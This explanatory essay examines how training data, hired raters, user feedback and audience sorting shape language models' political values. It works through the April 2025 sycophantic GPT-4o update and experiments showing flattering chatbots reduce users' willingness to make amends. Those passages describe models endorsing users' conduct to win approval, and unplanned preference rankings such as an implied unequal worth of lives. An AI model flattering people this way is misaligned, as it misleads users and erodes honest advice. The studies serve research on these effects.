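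*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined the published training text of three models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The study sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six collections and used two other language models to label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 percent of the pre-training text leaned either way. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every pre-training collection, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. In the post-training collections, the ratios were 4.5 and 6.3 to one. The true imbalance may be larger, because the labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

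The researchers then compared the text with the models' answers on eight policy areas, such as welfare and migration. For each area, they subtracted the number of documents opposing the policy from the number supporting it, and divided by the total. For example, 60 documents in favour and 40 against give a score of 0.2. They scored each model similarly from its answers to 239 political statements, putting each statement to it 2,160 times in varied wording. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 before post-training.

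Each correlation is based on only eight pairs of numbers, and the one for Pythia is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A correlation also can't prove that the text caused the answers, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) concludes nearly the opposite, that the models' political lean comes mainly from post-training, which either introduces it or greatly amplifies it. The researchers gave three models policy questions from a large American survey, both before and after post-training. On a scale where the average "strong Democrat" scored about −3, most of the models' scores fell near the political centre before post-training, and all three models scored around −2.75 after it.

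The two findings can be reconciled, because a correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together and ignores how large they are. A base model with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 on three policies correlates perfectly with a tuned model that scores 0.5, 1.0 and −0.5, although the tuned model's opinions are five times as strong. Base models also follow instructions badly, and the ones that Aldahoul and colleagues tested gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, so their place at the centre may partly reflect inconsistency. The first stage of training probably sets the direction of a model's political opinions, and post-training makes those opinions stronger and more consistent.

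Post-training doesn't need to contain much political argument to have this effect. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which examined issues before the US Supreme Court, found no significant correlation between models' leanings and those of their post-training data.

A controlled experiment shows more clearly what training data can do. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two popular sets of example answers and tracked their positions on topics such as immigration and abortion. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, while Alpaca consists of artificial tasks and answers. After training on WildChat, one small model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. When the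 same model was trained on Alpaca, that probability hardly rose, but the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 15 points.

### What hired raters can pass on

Raters who choose between a model's answers may have limited influence over its politics. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on standard collections of preferred and rejected answers usually changed a model's positions little, because both answers in a pair tended to express the same values. A rater given two essays in favour of immigration can reward the better-written one but can't reward opposition to immigration. One training method did, however, raise a model's support on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers built pairs whose answers clearly disagreed, training on them could change a model's values considerably.

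A modest majority of opinion in the training data can also become a large majority in the model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions whose majority answer differed between two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans. They built eleven training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and trained three models on them using five sequences of training methods.

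With every sequence, the models favored the majority more than their data did on the questions the training covered. For example, if 70 percent of the examples came from Democrats, a model that sided with Democrats 80 percent of the time would have amplified the imbalance by 10 points. The models also leaned towards the majority, but more weakly, on questions the training hadn't covered. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed closer to the mixture in the data.

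The choice of training method affected the amplification more than the choice of model or of the groups compared. An engineer who picks a method because it is cheap or reliable can therefore change how strongly a model takes sides without thinking about politics. Liu and colleagues used survey answers rather than the judgements of hired raters, so their results show a risk, not what has happened inside any company. If most of a company's raters share an outlook, however, they may influence the model out of proportion to their numbers.

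### Preferences that nobody chose

Some of a model's attitudes don't match anything its training data was meant to teach. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but they usually resembled each other and showed no clear liberal or conservative lean.

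In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that large models develop systems of preferences in this unplanned way. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between them two at a time. Then they tested whether each model's choices fit a single ranking.

Their method gives every outcome an average value, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model chooses A over B is

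P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If A has an average of 1.0, B has 0.5 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose A about 69 percent of the time. If the fitted values also predict choices that the researchers held back, the model's preferences are coherent in this sense.

The choices of more capable models fitted a single ranking better. The largest models almost never chose A over B, B over C and then C over A. Rankings also grew more alike as models became more capable, even across companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. Some of the preferences were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's choices implying that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones. It seems unlikely that any customer requested that ranking or that any employee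 wrote it down.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that these rankings amount to values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the statements that models had to evaluate and checked whether the models' preferences changed in a consistent direction. The models were much less coherent than the earlier work suggested. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found consistent choices in seven newer models, with fitted rankings that predicted 94 percent of held-out answers on average, but it reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. A ranking that appears only in questionnaire answers barely counts as a value, if a value is a lasting preference that shows in what a system does. Mazeika and colleagues had some evidence of a wider effect, since the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time when they answered open-ended questions,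 though these answers were still statements about imaginary choices.

### Whether choosing the data is a developer's decision

Those who attribute a model's values to its developers reply that developers choose the data and hire the raters, so if the data and the raters determine the model's values, the developers do too.

This argument is convincing where the developer's judgement guided the selection. When OpenAI kept the InstructGPT labellers who agreed with its researchers, the labellers' ratings partly passed on the researchers' views. A developer that has read *Value Drifts* could likewise choose example answers according to whether it wants its model to be neutral on immigration.

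A developer can also choose data for one reason and get values it never considered. For example, it might pick WildChat for its realistic conversations and end up with a model that avoids taking sides. Bhatia and colleagues think this neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to refuse or give neutral answers. In that case, the model reflects the decisions of a different developer, OpenAI, rather than those of the company that trained it.

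The reply is weakest for the text used in the first stage of training. Ceron and colleagues studied collections compiled by different organisations, including the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They picked models whose training text overlapped as little as possible, but the political profiles of the four collections from this stage still had an average correlation of 0.96. Filtering changed the strength of some positions, for instance on free-market economics, but not their direction. A likely explanation for the similarity is that the compilers all drew on the English-language web, which gave them similar material whatever they believed. The compilers may also have had similar politics, but this is a less likely explanation.

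GPT-4o's apparent ranking of lives suggests that developers can be responsible for a model's values without sharing them. OpenAI's choices helped to cause the ranking, since different training would probably have produced a different one, but nothing suggests that its staff value a Japanese life ten times as highly as an American one. Their wishes could hardly have affected the ranking before anyone measured it, though once they know about it and can change it, leaving it alone is a decision. The reply therefore shows that developers are responsible for what the data does to a model, but only sometimes that the model shares their values.

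### Changing the data

If training data is the main source of a model's values, replacing the programmers will affect those values less than changing the data or adding more of it. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what their training text contains, so that outsiders can trace a model's behaviour to it. They don't recommend equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text, because they think real political neutrality is impossible.

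Retraining a politically biased model on balanced data removes its lean only with some training methods. Liu and colleagues retrained models that already favoured one party. When the models learned by imitating example answers, a roughly even mixture of examples from both sides removed the lean, however strong. With a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, an even mixture left most of the lean in place, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of examples from the other side. With some sequences of methods, no mixture restored balance for certain models.

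A developer could also give a model a different set of preferences to copy. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, using profiles drawn from US census data, and trained a model to match the assembly's choices. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations the training hadn't covered, but the result also depended on how well the simulation represented real citizens.

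Developers who build on someone else's model need to check its values as well as its skills. Companies often train a small, cheap model to imitate a larger one. Liu and colleagues found that the smaller models picked up the larger ones' political and religious leanings even when the training text contained no explicit questions of opinion.

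## How users' ratings and choices retrain a model

A developer gets training data every day from the people who use its product, in addition to any data it commissions. Users press the thumbs-up button under an answer, pick the better of two answers shown side by side, or come back the next morning with another question. The developer can record these reactions and turn them into a reward signal, so that training makes well-liked kinds of answer more likely.

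The company can also use the records to decide which version of a model to release, as OpenAI does in trials with a small number of ChatGPT users. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. If a company always keeps the version its users prefer, the model drifts towards their taste even if it is never trained on their ratings.

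Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage figures are crude measures of what people want. Ratings come only from users who choose to give them. A side-by-side choice shows which answer a person preferred, but the person may not know which one is true. In usage figures, an anxious user who returns ten times a day can look the same as a happy one.

### How much weight approval gets

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot about a business plan with an obvious flaw. A candid answer, which points out the flaw, scores 0.8 on the developer's main reward and 0.5 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the developer puts a weight of w on approval and 1 − w on the main reward, the totals are

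- candid answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third. When w is 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.74 and the flattering answer 0.66. When w is 0.5, the scores are 0.65 and 0.75.

Users supply the approval scores, but the developer sets w, the weight on approval. The developer also decides how the main reward scores flattery. If the main reward gave the flattering answer 0.3 instead of 0.6, w would have to exceed about 0.56 for that answer to score higher overall. If the main reward gave both answers the same score, any positive w would be enough.

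### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes that staff had tested separately, including fresher data and better use of users' feedback and of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier conversations). One change was a new reward signal that drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

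Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The business-plan example shows how this can happen. Suppose the ratings get a weight of 0.2, and a second new signal that scores the two answers as the ratings do gets 0.15. With either signal alone, the candid answer stays ahead, so a team that tested one change at a time would find nothing wrong. Together they raise w to 0.35, and the flattering answer wins by 0.705 to 0.695.

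The checks before release missed the problem too. OpenAI's prepared tests mostly gave good results, as did the trial with users. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it. The expert testers didn't name it either. Some worried more about a change in tone and style, and others reported unease that was too vague to outweigh the favourable results.

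OpenAI staff monitored the release for two days and by Sunday saw that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let interested users try some models before release, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when trial results look good.

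OpenAI's account also suggests that the company's understanding of how people used ChatGPT was out of date. By spring 2025, people were asking it for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and the company hadn't made this use a primary focus. Flattery can do far more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

People who think AI follows its consumers can point out that users' ratings helped train the model to flatter, other users' approval got it released, and users' reactions after the launch contributed to its withdrawal. People who think AI follows its developers can reply that OpenAI's staff added the ratings signal, set its weight, decided what to measure, overrode their colleagues' doubts, and withdrew a model that the trial users had liked.

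The worked example suggests why neither side can win this argument outright. At w = 0.5 the flattering answer wins, but it would lose if users approved of both answers equally or if the developer cut w to 0.2. Since the result depends on both the users' scores and the developer's weight, there is no sensible way to say what share of the flattery came from each.

Neither OpenAI nor its users seem to have wanted this result. OpenAI's own rules discouraged flattery, and a user who pressed thumbs-up was approving one pleasant answer, not asking for a model that would endorse everyone's impulses. But some users were attached to GPT-4o, and when OpenAI later removed it, their protests led the company to bring it back for a while.

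### Experiments on flattering models

Controlled experiments suggest that the trial users' reaction was typical. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, all based in the United States.

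The researchers first measured how often 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed what users said they had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did. One set of tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts where the forum had decided that the poster did behave badly, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design, and any mistake in the poster's favour would put a model above it. But the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time, which is too often to be explained by occasional mistakes.

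The tests ran from March to August 2025, so they don't describe the models of late 2026. They do show that the April update exaggerated an existing tendency to flatter, because Cheng and colleagues tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released months before that update.

Each participant in the experiments received either a flattering response that approved of the user's conduct in a dispute or a critical one that disapproved. Two experiments used disputes from the Reddit forum, and participants imagined themselves as the person at fault. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They then rated how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

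| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, flattering against critical | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was weakest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use. Participants knew their own conflicts far better than a story from Reddit, so one conversation was probably less likely to change their minds. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery.

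Participants rated the flattering responses 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and in the live chat they rated their likelihood of using the flattering model again 13 percent higher. Many didn't recognise the flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. People may have preferred the first mainly because the second condemned them. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

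The preference was also fairly mild. In the live chat, quality ratings differed by 0.46 points on a 1-to-7 scale, or about 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale. If the approval gap in the business-plan example were 0.08 instead of 0.4, flattery would win only if w exceeded about 0.71. A main reward that penalised flattery could easily outweigh a preference this small. Side-by-side choices are riskier because a company may record only which answer won, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

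### Approval now and approval later

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the missing neutral option in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They asked 500 Americans to discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: one that agreed with the user, one that stayed neutral, and one that questioned the user's views. After three exchanges with each, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the version that agreed with them, compared with the one third expected by chance.

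People who chose the flattering version tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave objective advice. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want when facing a personal problem. They wanted understanding and validation far more from people close to them than from an AI system, but valued practical information about equally from both. So what people say they want from a chatbot seems to differ from what draws them to one.

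Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants in the AI groups each had 12 conversations about matters where easy approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the flattering AI felt increasingly understood by it, more so than people with the neutral one. They didn't spend less time with others, but they rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference is small, and the researchers had planned to treat the measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

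A thumbs-up records what someone approves of in the moment, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. A user may approve of praise for their essay because it seems honest, but would take the rating back on learning that the chatbot praises every essay. A grieving user may approve of comforting words and still be glad of them a year later. Both users give a thumbs-up, so the company can't distinguish the two cases by the rating alone.

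After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This could help a lot. Suppose that a month later, users who got the candid answer about their business plan rate it at 0.8, while those who got the flattering one have lowered their rating to 0.6. If the approval score is the average of the early and late ratings, it is 0.65 for candour and 0.75 for flattery, and w must now exceed two thirds for flattery to win.

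The three-week trial shows how this remedy could fail. Participants remained satisfied with the flattering chatbot but were less satisfied with other people, so even tracking how much they liked the chatbot over time would have missed the harm.

Asking what users would endorse on reflection also reintroduces the developer's judgement, because the developer has to decide how long to wait, what to tell users before asking them again, and which regrets count. A company that ignores ratings because users don't "really" want flattery could use the same reasoning to overrule any preference it dislikes. It is also still a guess that users would reject flattery if they understood it. Cheng and colleagues told participants about the manipulation only after collecting their ratings, so nobody knows how many would have changed them.

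### Choosing a chatbot by party

Users also influence a model by deciding whether to use it, since only those who use it can rate its answers. If people with different politics choose different chatbots (audience sorting), each company will receive feedback from a different group of users.

Whether people want a chatbot that shares their politics seems to depend on how researchers ask. Hall, who studied Americans' perceptions of political slant with Westwood and Grimmer, writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents didn't seem to want an AI that kept them in an echo chamber. But *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their political views, even though those chatbots left them less informed. People may dislike slant when judging an answer and still enjoy talking to a chatbot that agrees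 with them.

In a 2026 experiment by Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 1,884 Americans compared answers from four AI systems and later picked one to help them with questions, for which they were paid for accuracy. Half saw the systems' brand names and half saw neutral labels. Some started with political questions and others with general knowledge. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The parties' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the comparison task and by 19.9 points in the later one, even though picking a less accurate system could then cost participants money.

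In all, 71 percent returned to a system they had preferred before, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Törnberg and colleagues' figures imply a rate of about 65 percent with neutral labels and 77 percent with brand names. Brands therefore explain some of the loyalty, but most of it remained without them. Loyalty doesn't necessarily reflect partisanship, since someone may return to a system because it writes clearly.

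A chatbot's partisan reputation can be a poor guide to its politics. Hall reports that, among the major models released by late summer 2025, Americans judged Grok's answers to be the most left-wing. If that was still true of the version in the experiment, Republicans who picked Grok by name may have been responding more to Elon Musk than to Grok's answers.

Users sort themselves much more strongly when chatbots have an obvious political side. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between a chatbot designed to lean left and one designed to lean right. In it, 88.8 percent of liberals and 75.4 percent of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Companies have begun to sell such chatbots. Brookings'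 *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that new chatbots on conservative social media sites are dividing the market, though their quality is uneven.

Users seem to sort themselves outside the laboratory too. *@Grok Is This True?* examined posts on X in which people asked Grok or Perplexity, a rival AI service, to check a claim. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. When both systems rated the same post, they agreed only 52.6 percent of the time, so the two audiences often got different verdicts.

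### When each audience trains its own model

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether feedback from a partisan audience would change a model. They trained one copy of a model on feedback from a group of simulated users that was 90 percent Democratic, and another copy on feedback from a group that was 90 percent Republican. The questions came from Pew Research Center surveys, which record how members of each party answered.

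For each of 500 questions on which the parties strongly disagreed, the model wrote eight answers. Fifty simulated users then compared them. A simulated Democrat preferred the answer with the most support among real Democrats and rejected the one with the least, and a simulated Republican did the same with Republican opinion. The researchers trained one copy of the model on the simulated Democrats' preferences and another on the simulated Republicans', then asked both copies 160 new questions.

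The copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Chinese model, gave different answers to 40.9 percent of the new questions. The figure was 20.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 percent for Mistral-7B, a French model. The researchers repeated the process five times with each model, and every time the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, the same result in all five runs would happen once in 32 tries for each model.

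The feedback also changed the models' answers on subjects it did not cover. When the researchers left all questions on one subject, such as economic policy, out of the training, the two copies of Qwen still disagreed on about 40 percent of questions about that subject. The effect was smaller in the other two models, and their answers did not always shift in the expected political direction. A company that trains its model on ratings about immigration could therefore also change the model's answers on welfare.

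Mixing the audiences removed most of the difference. In a further test with an even smaller model, the researchers replaced some of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the population as a whole:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | New questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| All | 3.8% |

The last figure is a rough measure of chance. Two copies with the same kind of audience still disagreed occasionally, so a few points of disagreement in the other tests probably have nothing to do with politics. Each row comes from a single run, however, and the exact numbers would vary between runs.

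These experiments show that partisan feedback can divide models, but they exaggerate how much it would do so in practice. The simulated Democrats all backed their party's most popular answer, even if only 55 percent of real Democrats held that view. The models were tiny by the standards of 2026, and the answers were multiple-choice. Gentler training had much less effect. With a single pass through the data and smaller adjustments, the copies of Qwen disagreed on only 3.1 percent of questions and the copies of Mistral on only 3.8 percent.

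The 90/10 split is also much sharper than the partisan split among users of today's leading chatbots. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans chose between two systems, and their choices differed by 20 points, each audience would split about 60/40. The openly partisan chatbots come closer to 90/10. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and no moderates, the right-leaning chatbot's audience would be about 85 percent conservative and the left-leaning one's about 71 percent liberal.

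### A simulation of repeated choice and retraining

Companies retrain their models repeatedly, so the effects of user feedback may accumulate even if a single round matters little. If a model that leans slightly right attracts slightly more conservatives, and their feedback moves it further right, it may attract still more of them. Törnberg and colleagues call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral" and simulated it with 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds.

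In the simulation, users and models have positions from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4, while the models start close to the centre. In each round, users tend to choose a model near their own position. A model at position z, whose audience gives feedback that averages f, then moves to

z + η(f − z) − λz

Here η is how far the model moves towards its audience, and λ is how strongly its developer pulls it back to the centre. In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. A model whose audience stayed at 0.3 would settle at 0.25, or at 0.15 if the developer raised λ to 0.05.

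The spiral starts only if users are sensitive enough to models' politics. In the main simulation, a model at 0.10 with three rivals slightly left of centre would have an audience averaging roughly 0.15, so feedback would pull it further right. If users were half as sensitive, the audience would average about 0.08, and the model would drift back. We can't tell from the choice experiment which level of sensitivity is more realistic. The 19.9-point gap between the parties fits the higher level if people saw only tiny political differences between the systems, and the lower level if they saw differences twice as large.

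When the spiral started, the models moved apart and their audiences became more partisan. Both effects nearly disappeared when the researchers broke the link between each model and its own users, either by shuffling the feedback among the models at random or by giving all four the average feedback of the whole population. The models moved further apart when users tended to return to their previous choice.

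The simulation's models usually finished in the same order they started in, with a correlation of 0.974 between their first and last positions. A model's small initial lean, which in a real company could come from the staff or the training data, determined which consumers it attracted. An auditor who examined the models only at the end would find that each one matched its users, and might miss this effect and conclude that consumers had determined the model's politics.

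The spiral requires users to notice the differences that partisan feedback produces and to switch chatbots because of them, but nobody has shown that they do either. Companies also reveal little about how they use feedback, and a developer may filter or balance it before training. A developer could also keep one model for everybody and let it adapt to each person, which would prevent rival systems from diverging but might still give Democrats and Republicans different answers.

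### Whose feedback should count

A single company can easily pool its users' ratings and balance them before training, but pooling is harder across companies with different audiences. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data, common tests and independent audits. They expect companies to resist, because feedback is valuable and catering to existing users is good business, and they think governments may have to set the standards.

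Somebody would also have to decide whose feedback to pool. Pooling the whole population's feedback gives the majority its way on every disputed question, and Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that training could turn a narrow public majority into a large one in the model. So a company that pools feedback to avoid taking sides still has to choose between following the majority and protecting minority views.

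Hall considered the opposite solution, in which companies offer several models with different politics. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that this would lower the stakes, since no company would seem to dictate values to everyone. He also worried that people would pick an AI that told them only what they already believed. If each model then learned from its own users, it could become more partisan than the company intended.

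None of this would do much to reduce flattery. Pooling ratings counteracts political bias because Democrats and Republicans favour opposite slants, but Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that significantly changed how much people favoured flattering responses, so an average over everyone's ratings would still reward flattery. Offering a choice of styles doesn't solve the problem either, because most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the flattering version after trying the alternatives.

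Making a chatbot sound less friendly probably wouldn't reduce the effect of its flattery. In the first of Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes, flattery in a neutral tone affected people's judgement about as much as flattery in a warm one. ChatGPT's warmth setting may therefore change how pleasant the chatbot is without making it more candid. People trusted advice less when told it came from an AI, but the advice swayed them just as much.

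That leaves the developer's choices, which are how much weight to give users' approval and how the main reward treats flattery. Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will change these on their own, because flattery brings users back. They suggest that regulators require companies to test models for flattery before release. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model without such a rule, so companies do sometimes withdraw a model that did well in their own trials. But a company that makes its chatbot more candid risks losing users to a rival that doesn't, and a requirement on every developer would reduce that risk.

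## Whether a model shows its maker's outlook or mirrors the person asking

Training on users' approval encourages a model to agree with whoever is using it. But models from different companies also answer differently when they have no information about the person asking, and these differences are the strongest evidence that AI reflects its developers' values. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*.

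### How models describe political figures

Most earlier audits gave models political questionnaires. Few people use a chatbot that way, and a small change in a question's wording can change a model's answer. Buyl and colleagues instead asked each model to describe 3,991 politicians, activists, soldiers and other public figures, without mentioning their interest in its politics. In a new conversation, they showed the same model the description it had written and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positively the text portrayed the person.

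In one example from an early version of the study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), the researchers asked Claude about Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about American surveillance in 2013, and Claude wrote a short biography. They then presented the biography as written by "someone" and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. Claude answered "neutral".

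The researchers asked their questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, wherever a model officially supported the language. They also had GPT-4 label each figure with political tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, then averaged the ratings of everyone with the same tag. For example, if a model rated two environmentalists "positive" (0.75) and a third "neutral" (0.5), its score for environmentalism would be 0.67.

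The first step of this method resembles real requests to chatbots, but the final rating depends on both how a model writes a text and how it then judges that text. A model that writes unenthusiastic biographies but rates them as favorable could get the same score as one that writes favorable biographies.

Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Jais and Silma, two models built for Arabic speakers, were closest to the conservative and nationalist end of the range. The sharpest contrast was between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were much more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

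Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen favoured figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan favoured those associated with central planning.

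The language of the question also mattered. Answers in English, French and Spanish were generally more progressive than answers in the other three languages, and even a single model's ratings could change with the language. The text the model learned from in each language is a more likely reason than its company's outlook, which can't explain why the model rates the same person differently in Russian and in English.

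Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter given how widely people use these models (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026). The tests took place in November and December 2024, so they are a poor guide to how any company's current model behaves.

### Maker, audience, law and text

A Chinese company usually has Chinese staff, sells mainly to Chinese customers, obeys Chinese law and has plenty of Chinese text to train on. If its model describes a Hong Kong activist unsympathetically, any of these could be the reason, so the staff might actually admire the activist. A comparison between countries changes all four at once, so it can't show whether a model reflects its developers' values or its customers'.

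Buyl and colleagues largely concede this. They note that a company's region affects its training data, the languages its model has to support and how it moderates answers, and they say they did not try to identify causes. The title of their study therefore goes further than the study's design allows when it attributes the models' ideology to their creators.

Comparisons within one country are more informative, because the companies face much the same laws and train their models on much the same text. But Buyl and colleagues attribute the difference between the two Chinese companies mainly to audience. Baidu appears to build its model for the Chinese market, while Alibaba may want Qwen to beat Western models on international leaderboards. If they are right, one of the clearest differences in the study is evidence of consumers' influence, or at least the influence of the customers a company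 has in mind.

The American results don't fit the developers' known opinions very well either. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled xAI's, and Meta's resembled Google's. Someone who knew only the political statements of these companies' leaders would probably not have grouped Anthropic with Elon Musk's xAI. De Bie told Dolan that the models match common perceptions of their creators' views "fairly strikingly", but that describes Google and xAI better than the others.

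Teuken, a model from the German-based project OpenGPT-X, is better evidence that developers' values shape a model. Its developers set out to reflect European values more closely than English-centred models do. When the researchers questioned it in French and Spanish, it was a clear outlier on the progressive side. Because the developers announced their aim in advance, the result is less likely to be a coincidence. Even so, a model built from European text for European users might have been just as progressive without that aim.

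### How Americans judge the answers

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked people, rather than models, to judge political slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model had written each answer, and made 180,126 judgements. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

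An answer's slant could come from what it left out. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes an Alibaba model's argument that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance. Participants judged the answer left-leaning; it didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime. They perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning.

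Different ways of measuring the outlook of companies' models rank the companies differently, though the rankings should roughly agree if each company's models reflect its own outlook. Participants judged OpenAI's models the most left-leaning and xAI's the second most. OpenAI's had about four times the perceived slant of Google's, which participants saw as close to neutral. Buyl and colleagues, however, had found Google's the most progressive of the American models.

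A more recent survey gives a third order. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts on 20 disputed issues. Each participant first took a side on the issue, so the researchers could compare, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the liberal and conservative sides approved of the same answer.

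| Company | Buyl and colleagues, descriptions of public figures (late 2024) | Harrison, perceived slant (2025) | Stray and colleagues, approval by the liberal and conservative sides (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Most progressive of the American models | Close to neutral | 0.69 and 0.62 |
| OpenAI | Similar to xAI | Most left-leaning | 0.72 and 0.60 |
| xAI | Most nationalist of the American models | Second most left-leaning | 0.61 and 0.60 |

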